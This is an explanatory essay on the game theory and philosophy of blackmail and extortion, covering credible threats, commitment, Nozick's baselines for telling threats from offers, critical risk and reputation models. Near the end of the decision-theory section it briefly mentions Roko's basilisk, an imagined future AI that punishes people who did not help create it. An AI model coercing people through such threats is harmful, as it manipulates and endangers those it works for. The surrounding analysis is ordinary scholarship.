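# Punishing attempted blackmail: when refusal and retaliation deter coercion, including coercion by agents that do not yet exist

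## What blackmail is and when it pays

In game theory and decision theory, blackmail commonly means any attempt to gain something by means of a threat. Everyday usage and the law are narrower. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion*, a glossary entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI, uses "blackmail" only for threats to reveal information and "extortion" as the general term. Theorists mostly ignore the difference because they treat revealing a secret as just one way of doing harm. The blackmailer makes the threat, and the target can give in, refuse, or refuse and then retaliate so that the blackmailer ends up worse off for having tried. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, addresses which of these a sensible target should choose and whether it should decide before any threat arrives.

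Much of the theory dates from the Cold War. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, first given as a lecture in 1959, treated both blackmail and deterrence as coercion, which means influencing someone's choice by threatening them. Deterrence aims to prevent an act by making its expected result worse for whoever is considering it, whereas a blackmailer usually wants something done. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, calls getting something done by threat compellence, and analyses it together with deterrence because both rely on a conditional threat. A target who announces that it will retaliate against blackmail is therefore also making a threat, and has the same difficulty as the blackmailer in getting the other side to believe it.

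A few terms need fixing. A threat is a conditional announcement that the blackmailer will leave the target worse off than the baseline unless the target complies, the baseline being whatever would have happened to the target without the proposal. A threat is credible when the other side has reason to expect that the threatener will carry it out. A commitment is an arrangement or a disposition that makes an agent carry out a stated response even if, when the time comes, it would rather not. Refusal means only that the target does not comply. Punishment goes further: it is a cost that someone imposes on the blackmailer for having made the threat, over and above withholding what the blackmailer demanded. (Ellsberg uses "punish" for the other side's move, the blackmailer's execution of the threat.)

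### The example

Suppose that a blackmailer loses 1, in effort and risk, by sending a threat, and demands 10. If the target refuses, the blackmailer can drop the matter and lose nothing more, or carry out the threat, in which case it loses another 2 and the target loses 50.

| What happens | Blackmailer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The blackmailer sends no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | 9 | −10 |
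| The target refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat | −3 | −50 |
| The target refuses and the blackmailer drops the threat | −1 | 0 |

The example simplifies a good deal by assuming that a blackmailer who has received its 10 does not come back for more and that nobody else is watching. It still meets the conditions that theorists usually require. Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* represents extortion as a short tree of moves and lists conditions on the payoffs: surrender must be the blackmailer's best outcome (here 9, its highest payoff), surrender must leave the victim worse off than the default (−10 against 0), and carrying out the threat must be worse for the blackmailer than either dropping it or never having made it (−3 against −1 and 0).

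### Reasoning back from the last move

The standard way to solve such a sequence is to start at the end. If the target has refused, the blackmailer gets −3 from carrying out the threat and −1 from dropping it, so a blackmailer who cares only about these payoffs drops the threat. The target can work this out in advance. It would lose 10 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The blackmailer can predict this refusal, and it stays silent because sending the threat would bring it −1 and silence brings it 0.

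The blackmailer chooses the last move by comparing their own payoffs of −3 and −1, so the answer would be the same if the 50 were 5,000. Slantchev sets out to disprove the common assumption that a threat is credible if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener.

Working backward from the last move is a stricter test than the older one, Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a Nash equilibrium as a prediction for every player such that each does as well as possible given the predictions about the others. The example has a Nash equilibrium in which blackmail succeeds. The blackmailer plans to send the threat and to carry it out if the target refuses, and the target plans to pay. Given the blackmailer's plan, the target does better by paying (−10) than by refusing (−50). Given the target's plan, the blackmailer earns 9 and never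 has to carry out the threat. But if the target did refuse, the blackmailer would not carry it out. Game theorists call this a non-credible threat, and the refinements of Nash equilibrium that Reinhard Selten and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s rule it out. Myerson traces that work back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose examples of bargaining depended on who moves when and who knows it. The usual practice of collapsing a game into one simultaneous choice tended to hide those details.

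The result holds well beyond these numbers. Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) studies a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays. If the threatener would lose anything by carrying out the threat, it cannot extract money. If it would gain, for example by selling the compromising letters to a newspaper, the victim still pays nothing when the number of rounds is fixed, and the threatener carries out the threat. With no fixed end, there is an equilibrium in which the victim keeps paying and the threatener holds back to get the next payment.

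### Why people pay anyway

Real targets often pay when, by this reasoning, they should refuse. InvestSMART, an Australian investment site, recounts a 1950s bank robbery in which an elderly woman threatened to throw acid in a teller's face. Throwing it would only have lengthened her sentence, yet the teller handed over a bag of money. That must have been easier because the money was the bank's. A target may also give in without being sure that the threat is real. If the target in the example thinks the blackmailer will carry out the threat with probability *p*, it loses 50*p* on average by refusing and 10 by paying, so paying is better when *p* is above one in five. For a demand of 20, *p* would have to be above two in five. The Daily Beast's *The GOP Masters of the Credible Threat* explains Ellsberg's argument with a variant that fits this pattern. The robber notices more cash and demands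 the rest, and the teller now refuses because the threat doesn't seem likely enough to justify handing over the larger sum.

Experimental evidence also suggests that words alone affect behavior more than the standard analysis predicts. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) uses a game in which the first player can leave the larger share to the second (7 dollars for the first, 13 for the second) or grab it. After a grab, the second player can accept (17 and 3) or punish, which leaves both with nothing. In the standard analysis, the second player accepts because 3 dollars is better than nothing, so the first player grabs, and a message beforehand should change nothing. In the experiment, only some second players could send free-form messages. Threats changed players' stated expectations, raised the rate of costly punishment, and deterred first players from grabbing.

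Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this to anger. A second player who expected 13 and can now get at most 3 is frustrated by the difference of 10, and in their model the frustrated player loses utility in proportion to that frustration times the other player's earnings. Accepting is then worth 3 − *θ* × 10 × 17, where *θ* measures how prone the player is to anger, and punishing is worth 0. The second player therefore prefers to punish if *θ* exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. If both sides believe a threat, the second player expects more and is angrier if the first player grabs anyway, so their belief is partly self-fulfilling. The paper is still a draft and the stakes were a few dollars. The threateners were also protecting a share rather than demanding one, but the model does not limit anger to the wronged party, so a blackmailer who had counted on payment could be frustrated too.

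### When the blackmailer is committed

Now suppose the blackmailer binds itself, before sending the threat, to carry it out if the target refuses, and the target knows this. The blackmailer no longer has a choice at the last move. The target must choose between −10 for paying and −50 for refusing, so it pays. The blackmailer foresees this, sends the threat and collects 9. The only change is that the blackmailer has given up the option worth −1, which it would have liked to keep. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) centres on this idea, that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will lose $5,000 if he pays more. He shows the bet to the seller. Paying more than $16,000 would now leave him worse off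 than not buying, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The blackmailer can use the same device. Suppose it posts a bond of 3 that it forfeits if it backs down. After a refusal, dropping the threat now leaves it at −4 and carrying it out leaves it at −3, so it carries out the threat. Any bond above 2 would be enough, and the blackmailer gets it back if the target pays. Forfeits are one of four techniques Ellsberg lists for making a threat plausible. The others are binding oneself irrevocably, leaving the victim unsure what the rational course would be, and appearing irrational (or being irrational, for which his example is Hitler). Reputation can serve the same purpose as a bond. Schelling observes that an insurance company threatens a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen does because it has future claims to think of. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis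 published on a site about risks of extreme suffering, likewise notes that the one-shot, two-player model leaves out the signals both sides send to onlookers.

Once the commitment is complete, the cost of carrying out the threat hardly matters. Schelling describes this as a paradox of deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*. If that cost rises from 2 to 20, a blackmailer whom the target believes still collects 9. The blackmailer bears the cost only if the target refuses, and then ends up at −21. Commitment makes blackmail profitable by having the blackmailer risk more on the target giving in.

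### When the target is committed

Suppose instead that the target has bound itself to refuse and the blackmailer knows it. A threat can now bring the blackmailer only −1 or −3, while silence brings 0, so it stays silent, even if it could have bound itself. One way to arrange such a commitment is to penalize paying blackmail. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, which collects lines from Schelling's 1960 book, includes the point that such a penalty protects potential victims if it is severe and certain enough. In the example, "severe enough" means more than 40, because the target would then lose more by paying than the 50 it would lose by refusing.

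A target's commitment to refuse deters blackmail only if the blackmailer knows about it. Schelling says that a buyer who makes a commitment the other side cannot see gives up flexibility needlessly. In blackmail, a secret commitment can also increase the target's losses. If the target is secretly bound to refuse and the blackmailer is bound to carry out its threat, the target loses 50 when it could have lost 10. The order of commitments matters for the same reason. The blackmailer makes no threat if the target has visibly committed first, but an uncommitted target pays if the blackmailer has done so.

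Punishment is unnecessary when refusal is certain and the blackmailer knows it, because the threat already loses money. It becomes relevant when the blackmailer has some hope of payment, because the 9 it might win can then outweigh the 1 or 3 it might lose. Retaliation would make the losing outcomes worse for the blackmailer, but it would usually leave the target worse off too, and it would come after the threat had already been made and refused.

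### Two theories of rational choice

The commitments so far have all needed some device, such as a bond, a law or a reputation. A rational target might be able to commit without one, simply by being predictably the kind of agent that refuses. Whether it can depends on what rational choice is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what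 is in the opaque box and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory in *Functional Decision Theory*. It is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. They argue that in Newcomb's problem the prediction is accurate because it follows the choice, so the agent should not imagine its choice changing while the prediction stays the same. The agent therefore takes one box, which is worth $990,000 on average, rather than both, which are worth $11,000. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor is merely rewarding irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not how it reasons, though they admit that they have no formal account of which problems are fair tests of a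 theory.

The two theories agree that the target should refuse an uncommitted blackmailer, but they disagree when the blackmailer is committed and can predict its target. After receiving a threat, a causal decision theorist who has not bound itself beforehand pays, because paying yields −10 and refusing yields −50. A functional decision theorist compares policies, which are rules set in advance for responding to each situation, and refuses because an accurate blackmailer would not have threatened a target with a policy of refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for a blackmailer who acts through a machine. Prediction does not require both parties to exist at the same time, so the argument eventually leads to a claim made in 2015 in the comments on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, a post about an imagined future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it.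 The claim is that rational agents have reason to punish attempted blackmail harshly, so a future agent that threatens blackmail can lower its own chance of ever existing.

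## Telling a threat from an offer

A target that plans to refuse or punish threats must first be able to recognize them. A baker who keeps the bread unless the customer pays is also announcing that refusal will have an unwelcome result, and a target that resisted every such announcement would never buy anything. The usual test is whether agreeing would leave the target better off than some baseline, in which case the proposal is an offer rather than a threat. People who disagree about the baseline will therefore disagree about who is threatening whom.

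### Nozick's two baselines

The baseline test comes from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* ranks as by far the most influential early article on the subject. Nozick tried to list the exact conditions under which one person coerces another into not doing something. Roughly, the coercer must credibly announce a consequence that makes the act less attractive than refraining, and the other person must refrain partly to avoid that consequence. The consequence must also make the other person worse off. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes on the essay, gives Nozick's example of a listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker utters another word. Speaking would become pointless, but the speaker would be no worse off, so Nozick doesn't count this as coercion.

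A threat proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline if they refuse. According to Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Nozick distinguished two baselines, the course of events that people normally expect and the course that morality requires. Usually they coincide. People expect not to be shot for keeping their wallets, and morality requires that nobody shoot them. They differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner beats a slave every morning whatever the slave does, and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with the expected course, this is an offer, but compared with the morally required course, it is a threat. Nozick's rule is to use whichever course the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

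The same rule can also select the expected course as the baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts Nozick's example of a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and now also demands a disagreeable task. Morality presumably requires him to supply no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick suggests that the proposal is a threat. *Coercion* (2026), a later handout from the same course, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices also leaves customers worse off than they expected to be, yet he is only making a poorer offer. If the baseline is always the one the recipient prefers, very many proposals will tend to count as threats. That is a serious fault in a rule for deciding whom to punish, though it may do little harm in a theory of freedom.

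Rescue is a harder case. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond and a passer-by will pull the child out only for $1,000. This is a threat if people there normally rescue drowning children, because the passer-by would be withholding help the parent could count on, and an offer, though a repellent one, if they normally walk on. Most people would call the demand extortionate even then, because they think the passer-by ought to save the child for nothing. The parent's immediate problem is the same either way, since the child will drown unless somebody acts.

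### Threats and warnings

Schelling instead distinguished threats from warnings. Someone making a threat would prefer not to carry it out if the time came, while someone giving a warning is saying what they would do anyway. The blackmailer in the example is making a threat by this definition, because carrying it out would lower its payoff by 2. Ellsberg says that carrying out a threat is usually irrational or leaves the threatener worse off. Warnings don't have the credibility problem this creates, and a target gains nothing by being known to ignore them.

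It is harder to tell a threat from a warning when someone tells the truth in order to influence the listener. The notes on Nozick describe four versions of an employer who says the business will close if the workers vote for a union. The employer is making a threat if it would prefer to stay open but commits itself to closing to deter the vote, or if it doesn't care either way and announces the closure for its deterrent effect. It is giving a warning if it would prefer to close and says so only to inform the workers. The disputed version is the employer who would really close but says so in the hope of changing the vote. Nozick leans toward calling this a warning because only the announcement, not the decision to close, is meant to make the union less attractive.

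That reasoning seems right for a target choosing a policy, at least when the speaker's preferences formed independently of that policy. Workers known to vote for the union regardless would still lose their jobs. Someone who holds compromising letters and would profit by selling them to a newspaper is in a similar position. Under Schelling's distinction, "pay me or I sell" is a warning combined with an offer to hold back, though many people would still call it blackmail. Refusing won't prevent the sale, but a reputation for refusing might have discouraged the holder from collecting the letters.

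### Does it matter whether the threatened act is wrong?

White (2017) argues in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* that a threat can be wrong even when the threatened act would be permissible. This would rule out a shortcut suggested by the morally required baseline, which is to call a threat wrongful exactly when the threatened act would be wrong. An author may burn the only copy of his own manuscript, but it would be wrong to threaten to burn it unless someone agreed to a date. Likewise, someone might be entitled to tell a woman's spouse about her affair but not to charge her for silence. White still holds that the wrongness of a threatened act is enough to create a presumption against the threat. To support this, he compares two threats with the same demand. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee whose reports are late, but may not threaten to slash his tires, even if the employee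 would much rather lose the tires than the job.

That pair counts against the idea that coercion is wrong because it overwhelms the victim's will, since the permissible threat exerts more pressure. The objection also can't be that a threat gives people reasons they would not otherwise have, because a coach who makes late players run laps does that too and does nothing wrong. White also considers the view that coercion is wrong because the coercer is ready to do wrong. This view explains bluffs poorly, because a bluffer isn't ready to carry out the threat, yet someone who gives in to a bluff has much the same complaint as someone who gives in to a sincere threat. Another view is that threats take away options the victim is entitled to. But a man who threatens to pour beer over anyone who sits at the bar removes the option of sitting there and staying dry, and a man who takes the last stool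 removes the same option without doing anything wrong.

On White's own account, coercion pushes the coercer's responsibility onto the victim. The mugger makes it the victim's job to see that the mugger doesn't shoot. A friend who mentions that Ralph punches people who talk about his nose also makes a conversation with Ralph more dangerous, but gives up no responsibility of his own. This account explains the moral difference between threats and third-party warnings better than the simpler ones do, but a target can't use it to work out when refusing is worthwhile. A threat can wrong the target even when no policy of refusal could have prevented it, and the coach's threat, though permissible, would be pointless if the players were known never to respond to it.

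### Definitions for decision theory

Contributors to LessWrong have tried to define blackmail in decision theory by its incentives rather than its morality. In the obvious first definition, the blackmailer leaves the target with two options, both worse for the target than the default and one of them better for the blackmailer. In trade, at least one option is better for the target than the default. But the default is no longer available when the target chooses. A robbery victim, for example, can't choose never to have met the robber. A threat and an offer can therefore leave the target with exactly the same options and payoffs.

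A sceptic might conclude that "blackmail" is just a name for the proposals people have already decided, by reasoning they can't see, to turn down. The advice never to give in to blackmail would then be empty, because the hard part would be deciding what counts as blackmail. The sceptic has a point about a causal decision theorist who has already received the threat and made no earlier commitment. But the conclusion goes too far if the target is choosing a policy. The policy can affect whether a proposal arrives at all, so an outcome that is no longer available can still matter to the choice.

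Another attempt replaces the default with a Schelling point, the outcome that people expect one another to settle on without discussing it. Blackmail pushes someone below that point, and the outrage it provokes works as a commitment to retaliate. This fits the drowning child, since most people expect a rescue. It fails when the two sides expect different outcomes. When firefighters strike, the city may treat uninterrupted cover as the default and accuse the union of holding the public hostage, while the union treats decent pay as the default and accuses the city of the same. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a similar pay dispute, in which the union appeals to long-standing company policy and management appeals to the need to stay profitable in a declining industry. Its other example is the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default,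 while the Soviets assumed that countries could station missiles with their allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey.

Under a third definition, which does not depend on expectations, blackmail is an action that the blackmailer would not take for its own sake, that makes sense only if it gets the target to do something, and that the target would prefer the blackmailer could not take. But ordinary commerce can fit this definition too. Suppose a collector owns one of a pair of vases, and a dealer with no interest in vases buys the other to sell to her at a markup. He buys it only because she may pay, and she would rather have found it first. The definition would also cover a dealer who already owned the vase and cancelled a plan to give it to charity, or one who committed to not selling below a certain price. It also wrongly excludes a man who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to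 spare one, because he would carry out the threat for its own sake.

Armstrong's payoff conditions, which the running example meets, avoid part of this problem by requiring that carrying out the threat leave the target worse off than the default. A seller who threatens only to walk away does not meet that condition. But the parties can still dispute what the default is. Armstrong's two traders, one with food and one with water, will both die if they make no deal, and it is unclear whether "both die" can be the default when neither would ever let it happen. He suggests that settling on a default matters more than finding exactly the right one, since people can then adjust to it. That works for parties who share norms, but it is little help to a target facing a stranger who benefits from disputing those norms.

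### One case under two baselines

White compares a private investigator with a police detective, each of whom says "I won't investigate the theft of your jewels unless you pay me $1,000." The investigator may say this, but the detective may not, because investigating is the detective's duty. Suppose the jewels are worth $5,000 to their owner, an investigation would certainly recover them, and one unit of payoff is $100. Compared with getting the jewels back for free, the owner's payoff is −10 if she pays and −50 if she loses the jewels. These match the target's payoffs in the running example for paying and for suffering the threat.

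Without a deal, the private investigator does nothing, so the baseline is −50 and the proposal is an offer worth 40 to the owner. A detective normally does his job, so the baseline is 0 and his proposal is a threat that leaves the owner 10 worse off if she gives in. The case is borderline if the police in a town do nothing without a bribe. The detective's proposal is then an offer if the baseline is what he is expected to do (−50), and a threat if the baseline is what he is required to do (0). Under Nozick's rule it is a threat, because the owner prefers an honest police force. But whether she should refuse depends on what the detective would do if he were sure she would never pay.

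| If sure the owner would never pay, the detective would | Owner pays | Owner is known to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| investigate anyway, for fear of a complaint | −10 | 0 |
| do nothing, as usual | −10 | −50 |

If the owner assigns the first row a probability *q*, refusing costs her 50(1 − *q*) on average, so refusing is better only when *q* is above four in five. This calculation covers only one theft. If refusing would also discourage later demands, a lower probability would be enough.

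Owners lose money whether they mistake an offer for a threat or a threat for an offer. Suppose an investigation costs the private investigator 4, so she would earn 6 from the job. An owner who mistakes her quote for blackmail and refuses it gives up 40 and costs her 6. If the owner also punishes her for asking, other investigators will have reason to avoid that client. An owner who mistakes a detective's disguised threat for an honest fee loses 10 and gives the detective a reason to delay the next case. The detective also has a reason to look idle, because his demand looks like an offer when the police seem idle.

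### A usable test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. A target setting a policy cares about how the policy changes other people's behavior, so it can ask whether it would do better if the other side had been certain from the start that the target would never comply. If so, the target should treat the proposal as a threat. If the target would do worse, the proposal is an offer, and if nothing would change, it is a warning.

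The blackmailer in the running example would otherwise have stayed silent, leaving the target at 0 instead of −10, so the demand is a threat. The baker would otherwise have kept the bread, so selling it is an offer. The dealer's proposal is a threat if the collector could otherwise have bought the vase herself, and an offer if it would have gone to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes mention a disputed case in which Smith offers, for a fee, to give up watching television because Jones disapproves of it. Under this test, that is an offer if Smith watches for pleasure, and a threat if he took up the habit so that Jones would pay him to stop.

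The words "from the start" matter in Armstrong's example of a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them. He may have caught them by accident, or he may wait where such couples meet in order to sell them pictures. Other photographers may wait there with no such plan, but be the only ones still in business because the rest could not make a living. Although their intentions differ, both kinds of waiting photographer would lose the income that keeps them there if no couple ever paid. A test applied only after the photographs exist would miss this dependence on payment.

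The test has several known gaps. The target has to guess what would have happened, and the other side has good reason to mislead it. Armstrong's negotiators say that they can't control their army, or that their president is crazy, so that they seem to be helping to prevent the harm. A more determined blackmailer could turn itself into an agent that really wants to do the harm, so that its threat becomes a warning. The target can then ask whether the blackmailer would have changed itself without hope of payment, but that is even harder to check.

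The test's results can also differ from moral judgments. If the slave owner would have beaten the slave whatever the slave was known to do, his proposal is an offer, and refusing it brings only another beating. A state's warning that it will imprison thieves, however, counts as a threat, because a thief would do better if the state knew that punishment could never change his behavior and so didn't punish him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also notes that the line between extortion and legitimate threats such as prosecution is blurred. A target that resisted everything that counts as a threat under the test would have to defy the criminal law, so the target must judge separately which threats are legitimate.

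Haggling is also a hard case, because a buyer may gain by being known to refuse a high price but lose by being known to refuse every price. The test then has to distinguish the trade itself, which is an offer, from the seller's insistence on an unfair share of the gains.

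## Deciding whether to refuse

When a target knows it faces a threat and expects no others, its choice between paying and refusing depends on how likely the blackmailer is to carry out the threat. In the running example, paying is better if that probability is above 20%, which is the demand of 10 divided by the harm of 50. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) calls this kind of break-even probability the critical risk, though his example there is a government deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack before the other side does. He also uses the idea throughout his lectures on blackmail, and the mathematician Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, considers it Ellsberg's main contribution to the subject.

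The critical risk depends on how much the target would lose from each of two mistakes. A target that pays a bluffer wastes 10. A target that refuses a blackmailer who means it loses 40 more than if it had paid. The critical risk is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. A blackmailer can therefore get paid by making the threat more believable or by lowering the critical risk. Halving the demand or doubling the harm would lower it to 10%. The size of the harm thus matters a great deal to a target in doubt, although it made no difference when the target could be sure that the blackmailer would back down. Targets can also raise the critical risk by reducing the harm they would suffer. Someone who has already told his family most of what the compromising letters contain might lose only 12.5 if they came out, so he should refuse unless he is more than 80% sure that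 the blackmailer will act.

Real targets have to guess at all these numbers. The bank teller threatened with acid had a note saying that the robber had two men with her, and about ninety customers were in the bank. According to Casselman, the robber dropped the bag of $3,420 on the pavement just outside and ran away when somebody tried to return it. She may never have been likely to throw anything, but the teller could hardly have known that. Ellsberg concluded that because payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, successful blackmail is an art that logic can't settle.

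The calculation also assumes that payment prevents the harm. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) makes this condition explicit. In its model, an attacker steals the keys to someone's validators, the accounts that check transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and threatens to misuse them so that the network confiscates part of the owner's deposit. The owner should pay if the ransom is smaller than the loss and payment guarantees the validators' release. An attacker who has been paid could keep the keys and demand another ransom, so the attacker in the model commits to a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases the validators once the ransom arrives. Paying is less attractive without such a guarantee. If payment in the running example prevented the harm only nine times in ten, it would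 cost 15 on average, and the critical risk would rise to 30%.

### A blackmailer with many targets

The critical risk applies once a threat has been made, but whether anyone sends threats depends on how targets in general respond. Suppose a blackmailer sends the same threat to many people and a share *q* of them pays. A committed blackmailer, who carries out the threat against everyone who refuses, earns 9 from each payer and loses 3 on each refuser. It averages 9*q* − 3(1 − *q*) per target, which is positive when *q* exceeds 25%. A bluffer loses only 1 on each refuser, so it averages 9*q* − (1 − *q*) and profits when *q* exceeds 10%.

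Blackmail can thus be worthwhile even when most targets refuse. If the demand were 20, the committed blackmailer would need only about 14% of its targets to pay, and the bluffer 5%. Larger demands are harder to collect, however, because they also raise the targets' critical risk. According to similar rules of thumb in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well when the threatener can gain much more than it can lose (here 9 against 3), when the target has little to gain and much to lose by not giving in (here 10 against 40), and when carrying out the threat would hurt the target much more than the threatener.

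Unless every target pays, a bluffer earns more than a committed blackmailer. A blackmailer may still carry out a threat to influence other targets. Without that motive, one might expect blackmailers never to carry out threats, and targets to notice and stop paying. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extorter with twenty targets to convince. If one resists, the extorter burns down that target's shop or publishes their photographs, which keeps the other nineteen paying. The extorter may even want somebody to resist. In the running example, carrying out a threat leaves the blackmailer 2 worse off than dropping it, while a target who pays is worth 10 more to the blackmailer than one who refuses a bluff. Punishing a refuser is therefore worthwhile if it gives at least a 20% chance of keeping one other target paying.

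### Refusing in a crowd

A target that hopes to protect itself by refusing may instead be punished as an example to others. Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued* discusses American prosecutors who pile up charges so that the accused will plead guilty to a lesser one. For the threat to work, they must occasionally put someone who rejects the deal on trial and obtain a ridiculous sentence. A defendant who announces that he will reject every deal makes himself an obvious choice for such a trial. Commenters on the post disputed whether charging people under valid laws counts as blackmail, but a shopkeeper facing a protection racket has the same problem.

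The post uses updateless decision theory, which, like the related functional decision theory, chooses policies rather than single acts. If everyone followed the theory, everyone would refuse and nobody would make the threats. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, prosecutors would see that punishing these refusals did not change how other people behaved, and would leave the refusers alone. Since neither condition holds, the post concludes that even a perfect follower of the theory must sometimes give in.

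Suppose a committed blackmailer can threaten 1,000 people and knows how many will refuse, but not which ones. It threatens everyone if that is profitable and no one otherwise.

| Targets who would refuse | Blackmailer's total from threatening everyone | Targets' total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 250 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 700 | 600 | 38,000 |
| 800 | −600, so it threatens nobody | 0 |

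As a group, the targets do best when at least three-quarters of them would refuse, and worst when the number falls just short of that. Below the threshold, each additional refuser loses 40 and makes the blackmailer lose 12. Refusing helps the other targets only if enough of them also refuse, and a target who expects too few to do so does better to pay.

Commenters on the post suggested ways around this. Refusers could set up a common fund and make their membership obvious, or the group could reward whoever loses least by refusing. A target who stands to lose 12 rather than 50 gives up only 2 by refusing instead of paying, so the others could easily compensate him. Defendants could also exploit the courts' limited capacity. One commenter had seen estimates that plea bargains settle 90% or more of cases. If so, a general refusal to plea bargain would swamp the system. He recalled an attempt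 to organize such a refusal among the defendants of one district but didn't know how it had ended. Limited capacity matters because it increases the loss from carrying out the threat. If that loss were 20 instead of 2, the blackmailer would lose 21 in total on each refuser and need more than 70% of its targets to pay, so refusal by a third of them would be enough to make the blackmail unprofitable.

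When victims refuse together, each can also lose more if the attacker carries out the threats. On Ethereum, one of the penalties Bhudia and colleagues describe grows with the number of validators the network has penalized around the same time, so an attacker holding many keys could do more damage to each owner if all of them refused than if only one did. The penalty can be close to zero for an isolated case, but if the penalized validators held a third of all the money deposited, each could lose its whole deposit.

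### Reputation and the last encounter

A target may have its own reason to refuse if it expects further threats and later blackmailers can observe its answers. Refusing a committed blackmailer leaves the target 40 worse off than paying. Each later blackmailer that the refusal deters saves the target 10, so deterring five leaves it 10 better off overall.

Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox of 1978 casts doubt on this reasoning. A chain has shops in several towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs both of them money. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, retell the argument that the chain will never fight, even though fighting the early rivals seems an obvious way to frighten off the later ones. The argument starts in the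 last town. With nobody left to frighten, the chain shares the market there whatever has happened before, and the last rival, knowing this, enters. A price war in the second-last town therefore can't affect what happens in the last, so the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

If a target takes the chain's place and a series of committed blackmailers takes the rivals' place, the target pays every blackmailer. This holds for any fixed number of blackmailers, as long as everyone knows the number and everyone's payoffs. A long record of refusals wouldn't help, because the next blackmailer would still be certain that the target was about to pay.

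Such certainty is implausible, and deterrence returns once the challengers have even a slight doubt. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) suppose that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys a price war. An ordinary chain, which would rather share the market, then has a reason to imitate the fierce one, because sharing even once would reveal that it is ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts's model is closer to the case of a target with a policy of refusal. Fighting is always the less profitable response in any one town, but rivals see a small chance that the chain follows a fixed rule of fighting everybody.

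Kreps and Wilson derive an exact threshold for when a challenger stays out. The challenger gets 0 by staying out, *b* if the defender yields and *b* − 1 if the defender fights, where *b* lies between 0 and 1. Its average result from a challenge is therefore *b* minus the probability of a fight, so it stays out when a fight is more likely than *b*. In the last encounter only an unyielding defender fights, so the challenger stays out if the probability *p* that the defender is unyielding exceeds *b*. With two encounters left, an ordinary defender sometimes fights too, to be taken for an unyielding one. It does so just often enough that a fight raises the next challenger's estimate from *p* to *b*. This requires the overall probability of a fight to be *p*/*b*, which exceeds *b* when *p* exceeds *b*². Each further encounter multiplies the threshold by *b*, so with *n* encounters left, the challenger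 stays out if *p* exceeds *b* to the power *n*.

If *b* = 0.5 and the prior probability that the defender is unyielding is one in a thousand, challengers stay out as long as ten or more encounters remain, because 0.5 to the tenth power is about 0.00098, just under 0.001. Of a hundred challengers, the first ninety-one never try. The next one does, because 0.5 to the ninth power is about 0.002, which is above 0.001. An ordinary defender fights that challenger about a quarter of the time, and if it does, the estimated probability that it is unyielding rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. With a prior of one in ten, the value Kreps and Wilson use in their illustration, four remaining encounters are enough to keep challengers out.

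The committed blackmailer in the running example gains 9 or loses 3. Dividing both by 12 gives *b* = 0.75, so with the same prior of one in a thousand it would take twenty-five remaining encounters to keep it away. But the theorem also requires that the defender gain more from deterring one challenge than it loses in a fight. A threatened harm of 18 would meet this condition, since the target would lose only 8 more by refusing than by paying, and would save 10 from each deterred threat. A harm of 50 doesn't meet it, so the threshold doesn't apply as it stands. A target that would rather pay needs at least four later blackmailers to stay away to make up for what it loses by refusing once, so it has no reason to refuse any of the last four. A reputation for refusing is therefore worth most to a target that faces many threats, each of which would do it fairly little harm, and is worth little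 to someone who expects to be blackmailed once or twice in a lifetime over something ruinous.

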